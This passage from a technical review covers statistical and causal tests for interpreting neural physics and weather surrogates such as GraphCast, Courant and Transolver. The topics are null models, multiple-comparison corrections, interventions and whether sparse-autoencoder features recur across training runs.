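| Smooth spatial surrogate | The map's smoothness | Its position in the domain |
| Another simulation's flow | Both signals, including trends | Any link specific to one run |
| Untrained network | The architecture, the inputs and the analysis | Whatever training added |

A circular shift moves a series along by a random number of steps and wraps the end round to the start, which creates an artificial jump where the two ends meet. Yuan and Shou avoid the jump by trimming $r$ steps from both ends of one series and sliding the other past it by up to $r$ steps in either direction. $B$ is the number of positions where the correlation is at least as high as at the unshifted position, which is itself counted. The result is significant at the 5% level if $B/(r+1)\le 0.05$. Since $B$ is always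 at least 1, $r$ must be at least 19.

They prove that this test keeps false positives within 5% as long as one series is stationary, meaning its statistical behaviour doesn't change over time. The decaying shear flow has no obviously stationary series. A steady cylinder wake has one, but it is periodic. Nine of Courant's frames span exactly two shedding cycles, so shifting by 9 or 18 frames in either direction restores the original alignment. With $r=19$, a component that followed the shedding perfectly would tie with four shifted copies of itself and score $5/20=0.25$, which is too high to be significant.

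Phase randomisation splits a series into sine waves, shifts each by a random amount and adds them back together. The result has the same autocorrelation as the original at every lag. According to Yuan and Shou, the method is valid for stationary series whose values follow a Gaussian distribution, which excludes many real signals.

Periodic signals can easily match by chance. Two sine waves with the same frequency correlate above 0.9 whenever their phases are within 26° of each other, which happens 14% of the time if the phases are random. A GraphCast feature that seems to follow sea ice may just have a smooth yearly cycle. If that cycle is equally likely to peak at any time of year, it has the same 14% chance of correlating above 0.9 with a yearly cycle in sea ice. The evidence that the feature tracks sea ice would be stronger if it also followed unusually icy or ice-free years.

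### Surrogates for smooth maps

Brain researchers have the same problem with maps, because neighbouring parts of the brain tend to have similar properties. *Null map performance*, a benchmark for the brain-mapping software package NiSpace, tested null models on pairs of unrelated random maps. At a realistic smoothness, each pair contained only as much information as about ten independent observations, whether the maps had 70 regions or 400. When the null model simply shuffled the regions, 60 to 70% of the unrelated pairs appeared significant at the 5% level.

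For Courant, a comparable loss would greatly increase the correlation between a map and the flow needed for significance. The threshold would be about 0.58 with ten degrees of freedom, compared with 0.04 for 2,000 independent cells.

The spin test places a map on a sphere and rotates it by a random angle, which preserves the map's smoothness. This is the spatial version of a circular shift. It would suit GraphCast, whose maps already cover a globe, but some rotations would move a cyclone feature to the pole, where there are no tropical cyclones to match. Rotating only about the Earth's axis would be a harder test because it keeps every feature at its original latitude.

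Moran methods work on other shapes. They represent a map as a sum of patterns, from broad to fine, and randomise how the patterns combine, for example by flipping their signs. But two or three broad patterns can account for most of a very smooth map. As NiSpace points out, flipping their signs then gives only about eight distinct surrogates, however many the program generates.

*Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation through random rotation* (Koussis, Pang and colleagues, 2025) compared three methods of testing whether two brain maps are correlated, using 1,000 unrelated pairs of maps at each of seven levels of smoothness. The false positive rate should have been 5%. For the spin test, it rose from 5.7% on the roughest maps to 12.3% on the smoothest. For BrainSMASH, which shuffles a map and then smooths it again, it reached 36.3%. The paper's own method, which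 randomly mixes patterns of similar wavelength, stayed between 2.1% and 5.6%. It often missed real correlations between very smooth maps, because equally smooth but unrelated maps can match just as well.

These surrogates test whether a map's position matters, but they can't show that the map follows the flow. A Courant anchor that always stays just behind the cylinder, whatever the vortices do, could easily score better than surrogates scattered over the whole channel.

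### Pairing a component with the wrong flow

A more direct test is to compare a component with a flow it never encountered. Both signals keep their smoothness, trends and cycles, but this comparison removes any connection specific to one run.

Neuroscientists had reported that some neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, represent "action values", an animal's estimates of the reward it would get from each choice. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* paired such values with recordings from unrelated experiments. The recorded neurons could not have represented these values, because their animals had never taken part in the experiment the values came from. The standard analysis still classified 36% of neurons from a monkey's motor cortex and 23% from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats as representing action values, shares comparable to those reported for the striatum.

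Harris compared several tests on slowly drifting signals, and one of the best tests generated new versions of a signal that the experimenter had originally produced at random. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes this test for an experiment whose conditions change in random blocks. The researcher generates many alternative block sequences by the same rule and checks how well the recorded brain activity matches each one. If the activity is unrelated to the blocks, it should match the real sequence no better than the alternatives.

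Researchers who study surrogates can easily run the solver again with the same Reynolds number and different random initial disturbances, then compare the component's original activity with the new flow. For Walrus, the equations make enstrophy fall in every unforced run, so its values have the same rank order in all runs of the same length, and the best feature would score 0.85 against any of them.

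Researchers could compare a GraphCast cyclone feature's activity on 1 September with the storms on that date in other years. The season and the usual storm regions would stay the same, so only a feature that follows individual storms would match the right year better. This comparison is harder for Courant because the cylinder's size and position vary between simulations. A map might fit another simulation's vortices poorly just because the cylinder is in a different place. The paired simulations would need the same cylinder size and position but different vortex timing.

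### Untrained networks and dead salmon

Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps by repeating the analysis on a network with random weights. The same check works for components and shows how much of a match depends on training.

MacMillan and Ouellette trained a sparse autoencoder on GraphCast and found that the activity of its features peaked at periods of half a day, a day, half a year and a year. They then trained another on a GraphCast with random weights, and its features also had daily and seasonal peaks. The weather data contain these cycles, and even a network with random weights can pass them on, so daily and seasonal rhythms in the features are not evidence that GraphCast has learned anything about the atmosphere.

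They did see a difference when they plotted maps of the 20 most active features from each network. They judged that the trained network's features looked much more closely related to weather, while most of the untrained network's were active in particular regions of the globe. This is suggestive, but the comparison was made by eye. They had already measured how well the trained network's features detect tropical cyclones, with a best F1 of 0.48. Measuring the untrained network's best F1 as well would have quantified the difference.

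*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) argues that comparisons with chance or an untrained model should be routine. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many locations in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, and found some whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs.

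Méloux and colleagues list similar results for neural networks, including sparse autoencoders that find apparently meaningful features in untrained language models. In one of their own three experiments, they trained a simple classifier on BERT's activations to tell whether film reviews were positive or negative. The classifier did far better than guessing at every layer. But when they repeated the analysis on 100 versions of BERT with random weights, no layer of the trained model did significantly better than the random versions.

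BERT's activations can still contain information about sentiment, because the words of a review carry much of it and some survives a pass through random layers. Another experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations. The word representations explained about 45% of the variation before any of the model's layers had processed them. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. Learning in those layers can account for only the difference between the trained and random results.

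Surrogates are especially prone to this problem because their input is the flow itself. Some of an untrained encoder's outputs may follow vortices just because they are random functions of the velocity field. Such outputs carry information about vortices, but they are not evidence of what the network has learned.

A null model can also be too easy to beat. An untrained Courant would not predict a realistic wake, and its anchors would have no reason to oscillate at the shedding frequency, so nearly any accurate trained model would beat it on that test. Méloux and colleagues suggest several alternatives, including random rotations of a trained network's internal representation. For Courant, this could mean replacing the anchors' contents with random mixtures of them. The mixtures would contain the same information, so if they oscillated at the shedding frequency as often as the originals, matching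 that frequency would not be evidence that individual anchors have special roles.

Méloux and colleagues argue that better interpretability methods won't fix these failures without formal statistics, because many of the fixes so far, such as random baselines, are themselves statistical. They also call beating a random network "a low bar", because several incompatible explanations might all pass. They don't require formal tests for exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses. A researcher can therefore browse Courant's anchors without a null model, but needs one before claiming that an anchor tracks something.

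### Correcting for many components

Testing 64 anchors at a 5% level would give about three false matches if none of them tracked anything. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the level by the number of tests. Each anchor then needs a p-value of at most $0.05/64\approx0.00078$, which keeps the chance of any false match at or below 5%.

This determines how many null scores a researcher has to compute. Yuan and Shou and Méloux and colleagues use the same formula for the p-value:

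$$p=\frac{1+n_{\ge}}{B+1},$$

where $B$ is now the number of null draws and $n_{\ge}$ is how many of them score at least as high as the real component. The smallest possible value is $1/(B+1)$. To reach $0.05/64$, $B+1$ must be at least 1,280, so each anchor needs at least 1,279 draws. With only 100 draws, even a perfect anchor would have a p-value of 0.0099 and fail. For Walrus's 22,528 features, the same correction would take 450,559 draws per feature.

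Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict. It limits the expected share of false matches among those reported, instead of the chance of having any. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)}\le \frac{k}{64}\times 0.05 .$$

The researcher then reports the top $k$ anchors. If eight anchors match equally well, each needs a p-value of at most 0.00625, which takes only 159 draws.

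That procedure can fail for some kinds of dependence between tests, and Courant's anchors depend on one another because their weights sum to one. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version is valid for any dependence. *Assortative mixing in micro-architecturally annotated brain connectomes* used it with 10,000 null maps. With 64 tests, the correction makes the limits about 4.7 times stricter, so the eight anchors would need 759 draws.

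Another option is to apply each null draw to all 64 anchors and record only the best score. A real anchor passes if its score beats 95% of these best scores. This method accounts for searching across many anchors and for the dependence between them. It can work with as few as 19 draws, although more would make the threshold steadier. The scores must be comparable between anchors.

None of these corrections can make up for a poor null model. If Walrus's shuffled threshold were right, about 1% of the features would pass by chance, or roughly a tenth of those that did pass. But if unrelated features exceed the threshold 10% of the time, chance could account for all the features that passed.

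### Counting simulations instead of pixels

A 40-step forecast on 2,000 cells gives 80,000 values for each Courant anchor, all from one cylinder, one starting state and one wake. If an anchor fits that wake by chance, a finer mesh or more frequent frames would only add more values from the same chance match. To support a claim about new flows, researchers need to count each simulation as one independent observation.

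A test could use one number per simulation, the anchor's score minus its average score under the null model. If the anchor tracks nothing and this difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, the number of positive differences follows the same distribution as the number of heads in fair coin tosses. Among Courant's 30 test simulations, 20 or more would be positive 4.9% of the time by chance. After a Bonferroni correction for 64 anchors, an anchor would need at least 24 positive differences out of 30 to be significant at the 5% level.

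The researchers would also need a rule for finding the same component in every simulation, because Courant picks new anchor points for each mesh. For example, they could take the anchor closest to a point one diameter behind the cylinder. Choosing the best-scoring anchor in each simulation would bring back the selection effect, unless they did the same for every null draw.

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald's close comparison covers three simulations. Even if a feature had beaten its null model in all three, chance alone would produce that result one time in eight. Their ranking over all simulations together gave a higher best correlation, 0.88, but the relevant sample size is still the number of simulations, not the number of time steps.

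Weather models have only one atmosphere to learn from, so researchers have to divide its history into separate events. Liu and colleagues' study of GraphCast covered 205 cyclones at 2,115 times. Cyclones are better units to count than times, because a storm changes little in six hours. But storms in the same season share ocean temperatures and large-scale winds, so the most cautious choice would be to count whole seasons, and the study's data cover only two years.

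## Does the model use the component?

A component of a surrogate might match a storm far better than any null model does and still have no effect on the forecast. Similarly, a speedometer needle closely follows a car's speed, but moving the needle by hand would not make the car go faster. Better overlap or correlation scores can't show whether the model uses the component, because they all compare the component with the flow while the model runs normally.

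An intervention tests for an effect directly. It takes four steps:

1. Run the model and save its prediction.
2. Run it again from the same starting state, but change the component at a chosen layer and time.
3. Leave everything else alone and let the model compute the rest of the forecast.
4. Compare the two predictions.

The model, unlike the real atmosphere, can be run twice from the same starting state. Both runs also use the same weights, so any difference between them comes from the change.

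### Strengthening a hurricane in GraphCast

MacMillan and Ouellette intervened on the GraphCast feature that best matched labelled tropical cyclones. They found it by fitting a small classifier to each of 4,096 features from the eighth of GraphCast's 16 layers. Each classifier estimated the probability that a point lay inside a cyclone from one feature's activation at that point. The best feature had an F1 of 0.48, far above any single neuron's. The gap was much smaller for atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air. The best neuron scored 0.30 on these and beat the best feature of one of the autoencoders. No feature scored above 0.1 for atmospheric blocking, in which a weather pattern stalls.

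To change the cyclone feature, they multiplied its activation by $1+\gamma$ and decoded the result. They also added back the part of GraphCast's activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, so that its errors would not disturb the forecast. Because the decoder is linear, the whole procedure reduces to

$$v_i \;\to\; v_i+\gamma\,\alpha_i\,w ,$$

where $v_i$ is GraphCast's activation vector at point $i$, $\alpha_i$ is the feature's activation there and $w$ is the feature's direction, a vector of length 1. Where the feature is inactive, nothing changes. The intervention can therefore strengthen an existing storm but can't create one over calm ocean, and it begins around the storm whatever the feature represents.

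MacMillan and Ouellette tested the feature on a forecast of Hurricane Ida. The forecast started on 28 August 2021, as Ida began to intensify rapidly towards Category 4, and ran for 40 six-hour steps, or ten days. They repeated it with the feature's activation raised or lowered by 5, 10 and 50% at every step. Higher activation produced stronger predicted winds and lower central pressure. Ida kept roughly the same path and weakened after landfall in every run except the one with the 50% increase, which produced a runaway, unphysical storm. They report that every other cyclone they tried responded similarly.

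Repeating the change at every step creates a feedback loop, because a stronger storm in one step can activate the feature more in the next. If each step passed on a 5% increase in full, the storm's strength would compound by a factor of $1.05^{40}\approx 7$ over 40 steps. With a 50% increase, the factor would be about 11 million. The storm developed normally with increases of 5% and 10%, so GraphCast must damp most of the added strength.

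They then checked whether the altered storms obeyed physical laws. Air should be neither created nor destroyed, and the weight of each layer of air should balance the change in pressure across it. Both conditions largely held for Ida. A third check is specific to cyclones. Around the eye, the inward push of the pressure gradient should balance the outward forces on the rotating air:

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r}=\frac{v_\theta^2}{r}+f v_\theta .$$

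Here $Z$ is the height of a surface of constant pressure, $r$ is the distance from the eye, $v_\theta$ is the wind speed around it, $g$ is gravity and $f$ measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. At 50 km from the eye and Ida's latitude, raising the wind from 50 to 55 metres per second requires a pressure slope about 20% steeper. MacMillan and Ouellette calculated the wind from each storm's pressure field and compared it with the predicted wind. The two agreed well for moderate changes to the feature, so the intervention had altered wind and pressure together in nearly the right proportion.

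This result has two possible explanations. The feature might represent a cyclone as a whole, with its winds and pressure linked. Or GraphCast's later layers might turn almost any disturbance into a balanced storm, because they were trained on data in which storms are balanced. MacMillan and Ouellette raise the second possibility and leave open whether the test measures the model's internal concept or its ability to "self repair". That term comes from research on language models, where later layers can compensate for damage to earlier ones.

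The experiment shows that the feature affects storm strength. It doesn't rule out the earlier worry that the feature detects only strong rotation, since amplifying a rotation signal would also strengthen a hurricane. Raising the feature in a winter storm, which rotates but has a cold core, might help separate the two possibilities. If the feature represents tropical cyclones in particular, the winter storm should develop a warm core. The experiment also doesn't show that GraphCast needs the feature, because the feature was never reduced by more than 50%. Several other features also match cyclones, and they might sustain the forecast if this one were removed completely.

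### Scoring an intervention

Three numbers summarize most of an intervention's effect. Let $d(x)$ be the difference between the predictions at position $x$ with and without the intervention, and let $R$ be the region the component supposedly controls.

The **intended effect** is the change in the quantity the claim is about, such as the drop in Ida's central pressure for a 10% increase in the feature. The researcher should specify the quantity and the expected direction of change beforehand.

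**Share inside the region.** This is

$$L=\frac{\int_R |d|^2\,dA}{\int_{\text{domain}}|d|^2\,dA}.$$

If $R$ covers 2% of the domain and the typical change is 5 metres per second inside it and 0.5 outside, then $L=0.67$. An equal change everywhere would give $L=0.02$.

**Side effects** are the typical change outside $R$ divided by the model's usual forecast error there. In the same example, a change of 0.5 metres per second would matter little if the usual error were 3, but a lot if it were 0.2.

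The region has to move with the storm. If the intervention shifts a hurricane by 100 km without otherwise changing it, subtracting the two forecasts will show large changes at both positions. Researchers can avoid this by centring both forecasts on the eye first and reporting the shift separately. The share of the change inside the region is most informative in the first day or two, because weather is chaotic and even a tiny change eventually alters the forecast everywhere.

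### Which controls are needed?

A steady rise in storm strength with $\gamma$ sounds like strong evidence that the feature is special. But for small changes, almost any direction would produce one. If $P(\gamma)$ is the central pressure, then

$$P(\gamma)\approx P(0)+\gamma\,P'(0),$$

which is a straight line. It slopes one way or the other unless $P'(0)$ is exactly zero. Reversing a direction reverses the slope, so half of all random directions would strengthen the storm when added. What distinguishes a cyclone feature is the size of its effect, and measuring that requires a comparison.

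One control replaces $w$ with a random vector, applied at the same points and with the same strength. Both vectors have length 1, so the push at each point has length $|\gamma|\alpha_i$ in either case. If the real feature has a larger effect than each of 19 random directions, the result is significant at the 5% level.

This control is easy to beat, however. GraphCast's activation vectors have 512 numbers, and two random directions in so many dimensions are almost perpendicular. If storm strength responded to only one direction, a typical random vector would have about 1/28 of the greatest possible effect. A feature only loosely aligned with that direction, with a cosine of 0.2, would have nearly six times the effect of the random vector.

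An unrelated feature is a harder test because GraphCast's activations vary along its direction. The best candidates are active around Ida but match cyclones poorly. The autoencoder allows 32 active features at each point, so up to 31 others are available at any point in the storm. If pushing these features by the same amount strengthened Ida as much as pushing the cyclone feature, we would learn little from the label "cyclone feature" about what that feature's direction does.

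Both controls would also help account for self-repair. If random pushes that changed the storm's strength also left wind and pressure in balance, the balance would come from GraphCast's later layers and would not be evidence about the feature. MacMillan and Ouellette report neither control, so their result is stronger evidence that the feature has a causal effect than that its name is accurate.

### Deleting an anchor from Courant

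Courant makes it very easy to delete an anchor. Leaving out anchor $k$ in the decoder changes the prediction by exactly that anchor's contribution, $\delta_k(x)$. If that contribution is compact, the effect of deleting it is compact too, and $L$ is the share of the contribution that lies inside the region. The deletion therefore repeats the measurement of the map and provides no new evidence.

Deleting the anchor slightly earlier, before the decoder's weights are normalised, doesn't help much. With one attention head and no offset, the remaining weights grow to fill the gap and the prediction changes by

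$$\frac{w_k(x)}{1-w_k(x)}\big(\hat u(x)-v_k\big),$$

where $w_k$ is the anchor's weight and $v_k$ the velocity it supplies. This is close to zero wherever the anchor has little weight, so the effect is again local by construction.

A real test has to change the anchor before the processor advances the latent state. Kumar and colleagues use self-attention for this step, so each anchor's rate of change depends on all the others. If $z_k$ changes by $\Delta z_k$, then after one step of size $h$ another anchor $j$ changes by approximately

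$$\Delta z_j\approx h\,\frac{\partial f_j}{\partial z_k}\,\Delta z_k ,$$

where $f_j$ is the learned rate of change for anchor $j$. Nothing in the architecture confines this effect to the anchor's neighbourhood. If the effect does travel in a physically sensible way, the network must have learned that.

Changing the anchor labelled as near-wake shedding at the start should alter the vortices just behind the cylinder. The disturbance should then move downstream with them at a little under 1.3 cylinder diameters per frame. The flow upstream should change much less, but it should still change, because pressure in an incompressible fluid responds everywhere at once.

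### Swapping instead of deleting

Setting an anchor's contents to zero could push the processor into a state unlike anything in its training data, and the forecast might fail for that reason alone. Swapping in contents from another moment of the same simulation is less likely to cause this problem. In Courant's wake, two frames span 20 seconds, or 160° of the 45-second shedding cycle, so replacing the anchor's vector with its value from two frames later would supply information about a nearly opposite phase. If the processor relies on this anchor for the timing of shedding, later vortices should arrive early or late. If it doesn't, the other anchors should restore the wake's original timing.

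A vector from nine frames later also serves as a control because the flow has completed two full cycles by then. It should be almost the same as the original, so swapping it in should change almost nothing. The researcher should also swap the vector at an anchor near the inlet for one from two frames away, which should have little effect on shedding.

A null result would be harder to interpret. Courant's encoder mixes the anchors before the processor starts, so several may hold the same information. If either of two anchors can maintain the shedding on its own, swapping only one won't change the wake, but swapping both will. Researchers should therefore test groups of anchors before concluding that the model doesn't use them.

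Swapping also suits models made of experts. In *ProPhy*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) added experts to video generators, which produce footage from a text description without solving physical equations. They trained the experts' router to recognise physical phenomena such as combustion and reflection. To get training labels for individual patches of video, they took a vision-language model's attention while it described a phenomenon and subtracted its attention while it answered a generic question.

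A match between an expert's map and a phenomenon is therefore partly a result of training, so it doesn't show what the generator learned by itself. On a benchmark of physical realism, the share of videos that both looked physically plausible and followed the text rose from 22.3 to 26.7% for one generator and from 24.8 to 26.5% for another. That gain doesn't show what each expert does, since the extra training and parameters could also have helped. A more direct test would be to send patches that show fire to the reflection expert. If the experts have the roles their labels suggest, the fire should become less realistic while the rest of the scene stays much the same.

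### Transolver without its attention

Transolver is the clearest case in which later experiments tested an interpretation based on visualizations. Wu and colleagues presented its slices as learned physical states. In their account, attention between the slices' tokens captures the interactions between these states, and each layer then sends the results back to the mesh points.

They gave two reasons why slices should become physically consistent. Points with similar features receive similar slice weights, and training should favour slices that don't mix different states, because attention operates on the tokens and mixed tokens would interfere with it.

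Besides the pictures, there is some evidence from retrained models. Replacing the learned slices with fixed squares raised the error by 20 to 83% on five benchmarks. This shows that letting the grouping depend on the input helps, but the only alternative tested was a fixed grid, so we can't conclude that the groups are physical states.

The same group kept the physical interpretation in later versions. *Transolver++* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original slices could become hard to tell apart, especially on large meshes. If every point belongs equally to every slice, all the tokens are the same average. The paper adds a mechanism that sharpens the assignments, and again uses pictures to argue that the new slices fit the physics. *Transolver-3* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends the design to meshes of more than 160 million cells and still credits the physical states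 with "good interpretability".

Meanwhile, a different group questioned the mechanism. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Transolver is a Linear Transformer*, showed that a Transolver layer has the form

$$H'=\varphi\;\mathcal G\big(\psi^{\top}V\big).$$

The matrix $V$ holds the features of the mesh points, $\psi^{\top}$ averages them into slices, $\mathcal G$ is the attention between slices, and $\varphi$ sends the results back to the points. Without $\mathcal G$, this is linear attention, a standard substitute for ordinary attention that needs less computation. Removing $\mathcal G$ and retraining reduced the error by 19% on a porous-flow problem and by 7% on a solid-stress problem. The paper still illustrates its own model with pictures of slices, which it describes as more diverse than Transolver's.

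Wen and Mishra (2026), in *Does Transolver really need a Transformer?*, tested the design on nine three-dimensional benchmarks, mostly airflow around cars and wings. They changed one part at a time and trained each version from scratch. The table gives each version's error relative to the full model.

| Change to the model | Relative error across the nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Replace attention between slices with a fixed linear map on each token | 0.97 to 1.08 |
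| Reuse the first layer's slices in every layer | 1.00 to 1.17 |
| Remove the slices and the attention, so points can't exchange information | 1.04 to 5.6 |
| Form slices once, run attention on the tokens, and return to the points once | 2.2 to 6.8 |

The linear map is learned, but after training it is the same for every input, and the tokens no longer interact within the layer. The error stayed within 3% of the original on seven benchmarks, but rose by 3.8% on another and by 7.9% on car surfaces in the DrivAerML dataset. On the car surfaces, a learned table of constants that mixed the tokens the same way for every input brought the error 1.6% below the original. Some mixing between tokens may therefore help on that task, but the mixing doesn't require attention.

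Hu and colleagues suggested that attention became unnecessary because their model uses separate weights to form the slices and to send results back. Wen and Mishra tested all four combinations of shared or separate weights, with and without attention. On car surfaces from another dataset, the four errors were within 1.05% of one another, so separate weights were not the reason.

They also proved that the network can, in principle, approximate any continuous solution operator even if its slices have no spatial pattern. The proof assigns every point equally to every slice, so each token is the average over the whole domain, and relies on large networks that act on each point separately for the rest of the approximation. The proof does not establish how accurate a network of practical size will be. Reusing the first layer's slices raised the error by up to 17%, even though it has the same theoretical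 guarantee.

These results undermine the original claim that Transolver owes its accuracy to attention between physical states. They also weaken the argument that attention makes the slices physical. On DrivAerML, Wen and Mishra found slices that resembled parts of a car, such as the front and the sides, both with and without attention, so two different mechanisms can produce the same kind of picture.

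The claim that slicing matters is now better supported. Removing slicing raised the error on every benchmark, and on most of them the increase was far more than a larger network could offset. The evidence that learned slices outperform fixed squares is unaffected. Whether slices correspond to physical states remains untested, because none of these papers compares them with independently defined states.

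The evidence that slices stay the same without attention is also limited. Wen and Mishra matched the slices of the two models and report cosine similarities of 0.82, 0.72 and 0.69 for the three closest pairs out of 32. Slice weights are never negative, so even unrelated maps have a positive cosine similarity unless their averages are subtracted first. It would be 0.75 for two unrelated maps with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Real slices are probably more concentrated, which would lower this chance level, but the similarities still need to be compared with a null model. In the last layer, the average entropy at each point was 2.48 with attention and 2.22 without. A typical point was therefore shared among the equivalent of about 12 equally weighted slices with attention and 9 without, though a picture of one slice can make the division look much sharper.

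Retraining shows that a network can reach nearly the same accuracy without attention between slices, but a Transolver trained with that attention may still depend on it. To test this, a researcher would have to disable the attention in the trained model, without retraining, and measure the error.

The worst version in the table compresses the flow into tokens once and expands it once, as Courant does. Adding four blocks of further processing at each point after the expansion cut its relative error from 2.87 to 1.28 on one car benchmark and from 6.31 to 3.02 on another. Courant's decoder is linear in what the tokens supply, so its prediction can be split exactly into anchor contributions. This simple decoder may be part of the reason Courant is less accurate than Transolver on the cylinder flow, although the two designs differ in other ways.

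### Does influence travel as physics requires?

Interventions can also test a whole surrogate, with no labelled component. The researcher changes the input slightly at position $y$ and measures how the prediction changes at position $x$. For very small changes, the ratio is the sensitivity

$$S(x,y)=\frac{\partial \hat u(x)}{\partial u(y)},$$

which software can compute directly from the network. The same calculation works for a component if its activation takes the place of $u(y)$. MacMillan and Ouellette note that such a gradient is a linear approximation to their intervention, so it can't reveal effects like the runaway storm.

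Physics limits where the sensitivity should be large. In GraphCast's six-hour step, a jet stream of 100 metres per second carries air about 2,200 km, and sound travels about 7,300 km, so no physical signal in the atmosphere's flow should arrive from much further away. GraphCast passes messages along long-distance mesh connections 16 times per step, so its architecture alone doesn't enforce this limit. A researcher could measure what share of the squared sensitivity comes from within the limit.

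It would not always be a mistake for a forecast to respond to a distant change before any physical signal could arrive. A surrogate predicts from statistical relationships, and distant weather can contain information about something missing from the input. GraphCast, for example, receives no sea-ice data and may infer the ice from other variables. A model that relies on such relationships might be accurate on ordinary weather but respond wrongly when someone alters one region and leaves the rest unchanged.

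Wen and Mishra's results provide a rough check of the same kind. In slow air flow, the pressure at one point depends on the whole shape of the car, while surface friction depends more on nearby geometry. Preventing points from exchanging information should therefore damage pressure predictions most. Pressure error did grow most on every aerodynamic benchmark, by a factor of 1.8 to 14.8, compared with 1.3 to 5.0 for velocity or surface friction. The least affected test flow was a decaying vortex, where the input already contains the current velocity at every point and the model predicts only a short time ahead.

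## Would another training run find the same components?

An experiment that strengthens a hurricane by raising one GraphCast feature tests only one trained network and one sparse autoencoder. Training starts from random values set by a number called the seed, and a different seed could produce an equally accurate network with different parts. If Kumar and colleagues trained Courant again, the new network might have no anchor that responds to shedding in the near wake.

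### Different parts, same prediction

Two training runs may find the same parts in a different order. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that reordering an autoencoder's features, along with their weights, doesn't change what it computes. Comparing feature 12 in one run with feature 12 in another is therefore meaningless. Courant's anchors are easier to match across runs because each starts from a point in space, and two runs could use the same points.

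Mixing is a harder problem. Suppose the predicted speed is 4 in the near wake and 2 in the far wake. In one run, component A supplies 4 and 0 in the two places, and component B supplies 0 and 2. In another run, C supplies 3 and 1, and D supplies 1 and 1. Both pairs add up to the same field, but only the first divides the wake into regions. Their sums also stay equal at every later moment if C is always three quarters of A plus half of B, and D is the rest. Courant can't produce every such mixture, because its maps must come from softmax weights, but both pairs give the same training loss.

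Even one trained network can represent the same flow in several ways. *Same Target, Different Origins* (2026) notes that a neural solver's internal states can differ when it reaches the same moment from different starting times, even though the decoded predictions are close.

Classical modal analysis has a similar ambiguity. Kumar and colleagues compare their anchor contributions to the fixed spatial patterns of proper orthogonal decomposition (POD). A row of vortices moving downstream is roughly a travelling wave, and for any angle $\theta$,

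$$\cos(kx-\omega t)=\cos(kx-\theta)\cos(\omega t-\theta)+\sin(kx-\theta)\sin(\omega t-\theta),$$

where $k=2\pi/\lambda$ and $\omega=2\pi f$. Each term on the right is a fixed pattern multiplied by a strength that varies in time. POD ranks patterns by how much of the flow's variance they capture, but these two capture half each, whatever the value of $\theta$. The data determine the plane that contains both patterns, but not which two patterns in that plane to use. Increasing $\theta$ by 90° slides both patterns a quarter of a wavelength downstream, or nearly 1.5 cylinder diameters. In a real wake, one pattern captures slightly more variance than the other, but a small change in the data can still rotate the pair.

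### Retraining and refitting

Researchers can retrain the surrogate, which may change how it works internally, or keep the same surrogate and refit the sparse autoencoder, which changes only the description of its activations. Liu and colleagues refitted the autoencoder with five seeds, and the best cyclone feature's F1 at layer 8 ranged from 0.345 to 0.512. Because they used the same GraphCast each time, this spread comes entirely from the autoencoders.

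Courant's anchors are part of the surrogate itself, so testing whether they recur means retraining it. Kumar and colleagues list a single random seed, 42, for their industrial benchmarks, which include the cylinder flow, so their results can't show how often training produces an anchor that fits a given label. If a label fits in all $n$ independent runs, the lowest success rate compatible with that result at the 5% level is $0.05^{1/n}$, which is 5% for one run and 74% for ten.

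Researchers can compare feature directions across refitted autoencoders because these describe the same activations. Two separately trained surrogates have different internal coordinates, so a direction in one has no fixed meaning in the other. Researchers can instead run both surrogates on the same flow and correlate the maps they produce over the physical domain.

### Measuring agreement between runs

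The usual first step is to pair each component in one run with exactly one in the other, so that the total similarity is as high as possible. A standard method called the Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose reporting the mean similarity after matching:

$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac1n\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|a_i\cdot b_{\pi(i)}|}{\|a_i\|\,\|b_{\pi(i)}\|}.$$

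Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the feature directions in the two runs, and $\pi$ is the pairing. For maps, subtracting each map's average first turns the similarities into correlations. Suppose three components from each run have these similarities:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

A and B are both most similar to X. Pairing A with X would leave B with a poor partner, for a total of at most 1.60. The best pairing is A with Y, B with X and C with Z, which totals 2.05 and has a mean of 0.68. The mean doesn't show that C has no good counterpart, so researchers often also report the share of components above a cutoff, which here is two out of three for a cutoff of 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports a mean, a share above 0.7, and a stricter count of "shared" features.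 A feature counts as shared only if it has the same partner when matched by encoder directions as when matched by decoder directions, and both similarities are above 0.7.

Matching can miss agreement between whole groups of components. To compare the spaces that two groups span, let the columns of $Q_1$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the first space, and define $Q_2$ the same way for the second. The singular values of $Q_1^{\top}Q_2$ are the cosines of the angles between the spaces. If all the angles are zero, the spaces are identical.

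For the travelling wave, if one run's two modes are a 45° rotation of the other's, both angles between the planes they span are zero, but the mean similarity after matching is 0.71. This is the lowest mean any rotation can give, because the two possible pairings give $|\cos\theta|$ and $|\sin\theta|$, and matching keeps the larger. A cutoff of 0.7 would therefore count both modes as recovered even though their peaks had moved an eighth of a wavelength.

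### What happens when researchers refit the autoencoder

Most of the evidence comes from language models. Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders with different random seeds on the same activations, in the same order, from Pythia 160M, a small language model. Each autoencoder had 32,768 features, and only 42% were shared under the strict definition. When they trained nine autoencoders with different seeds, about 35% of an autoencoder's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Two larger autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds, each with about 131,000 features, shared 30% of them.

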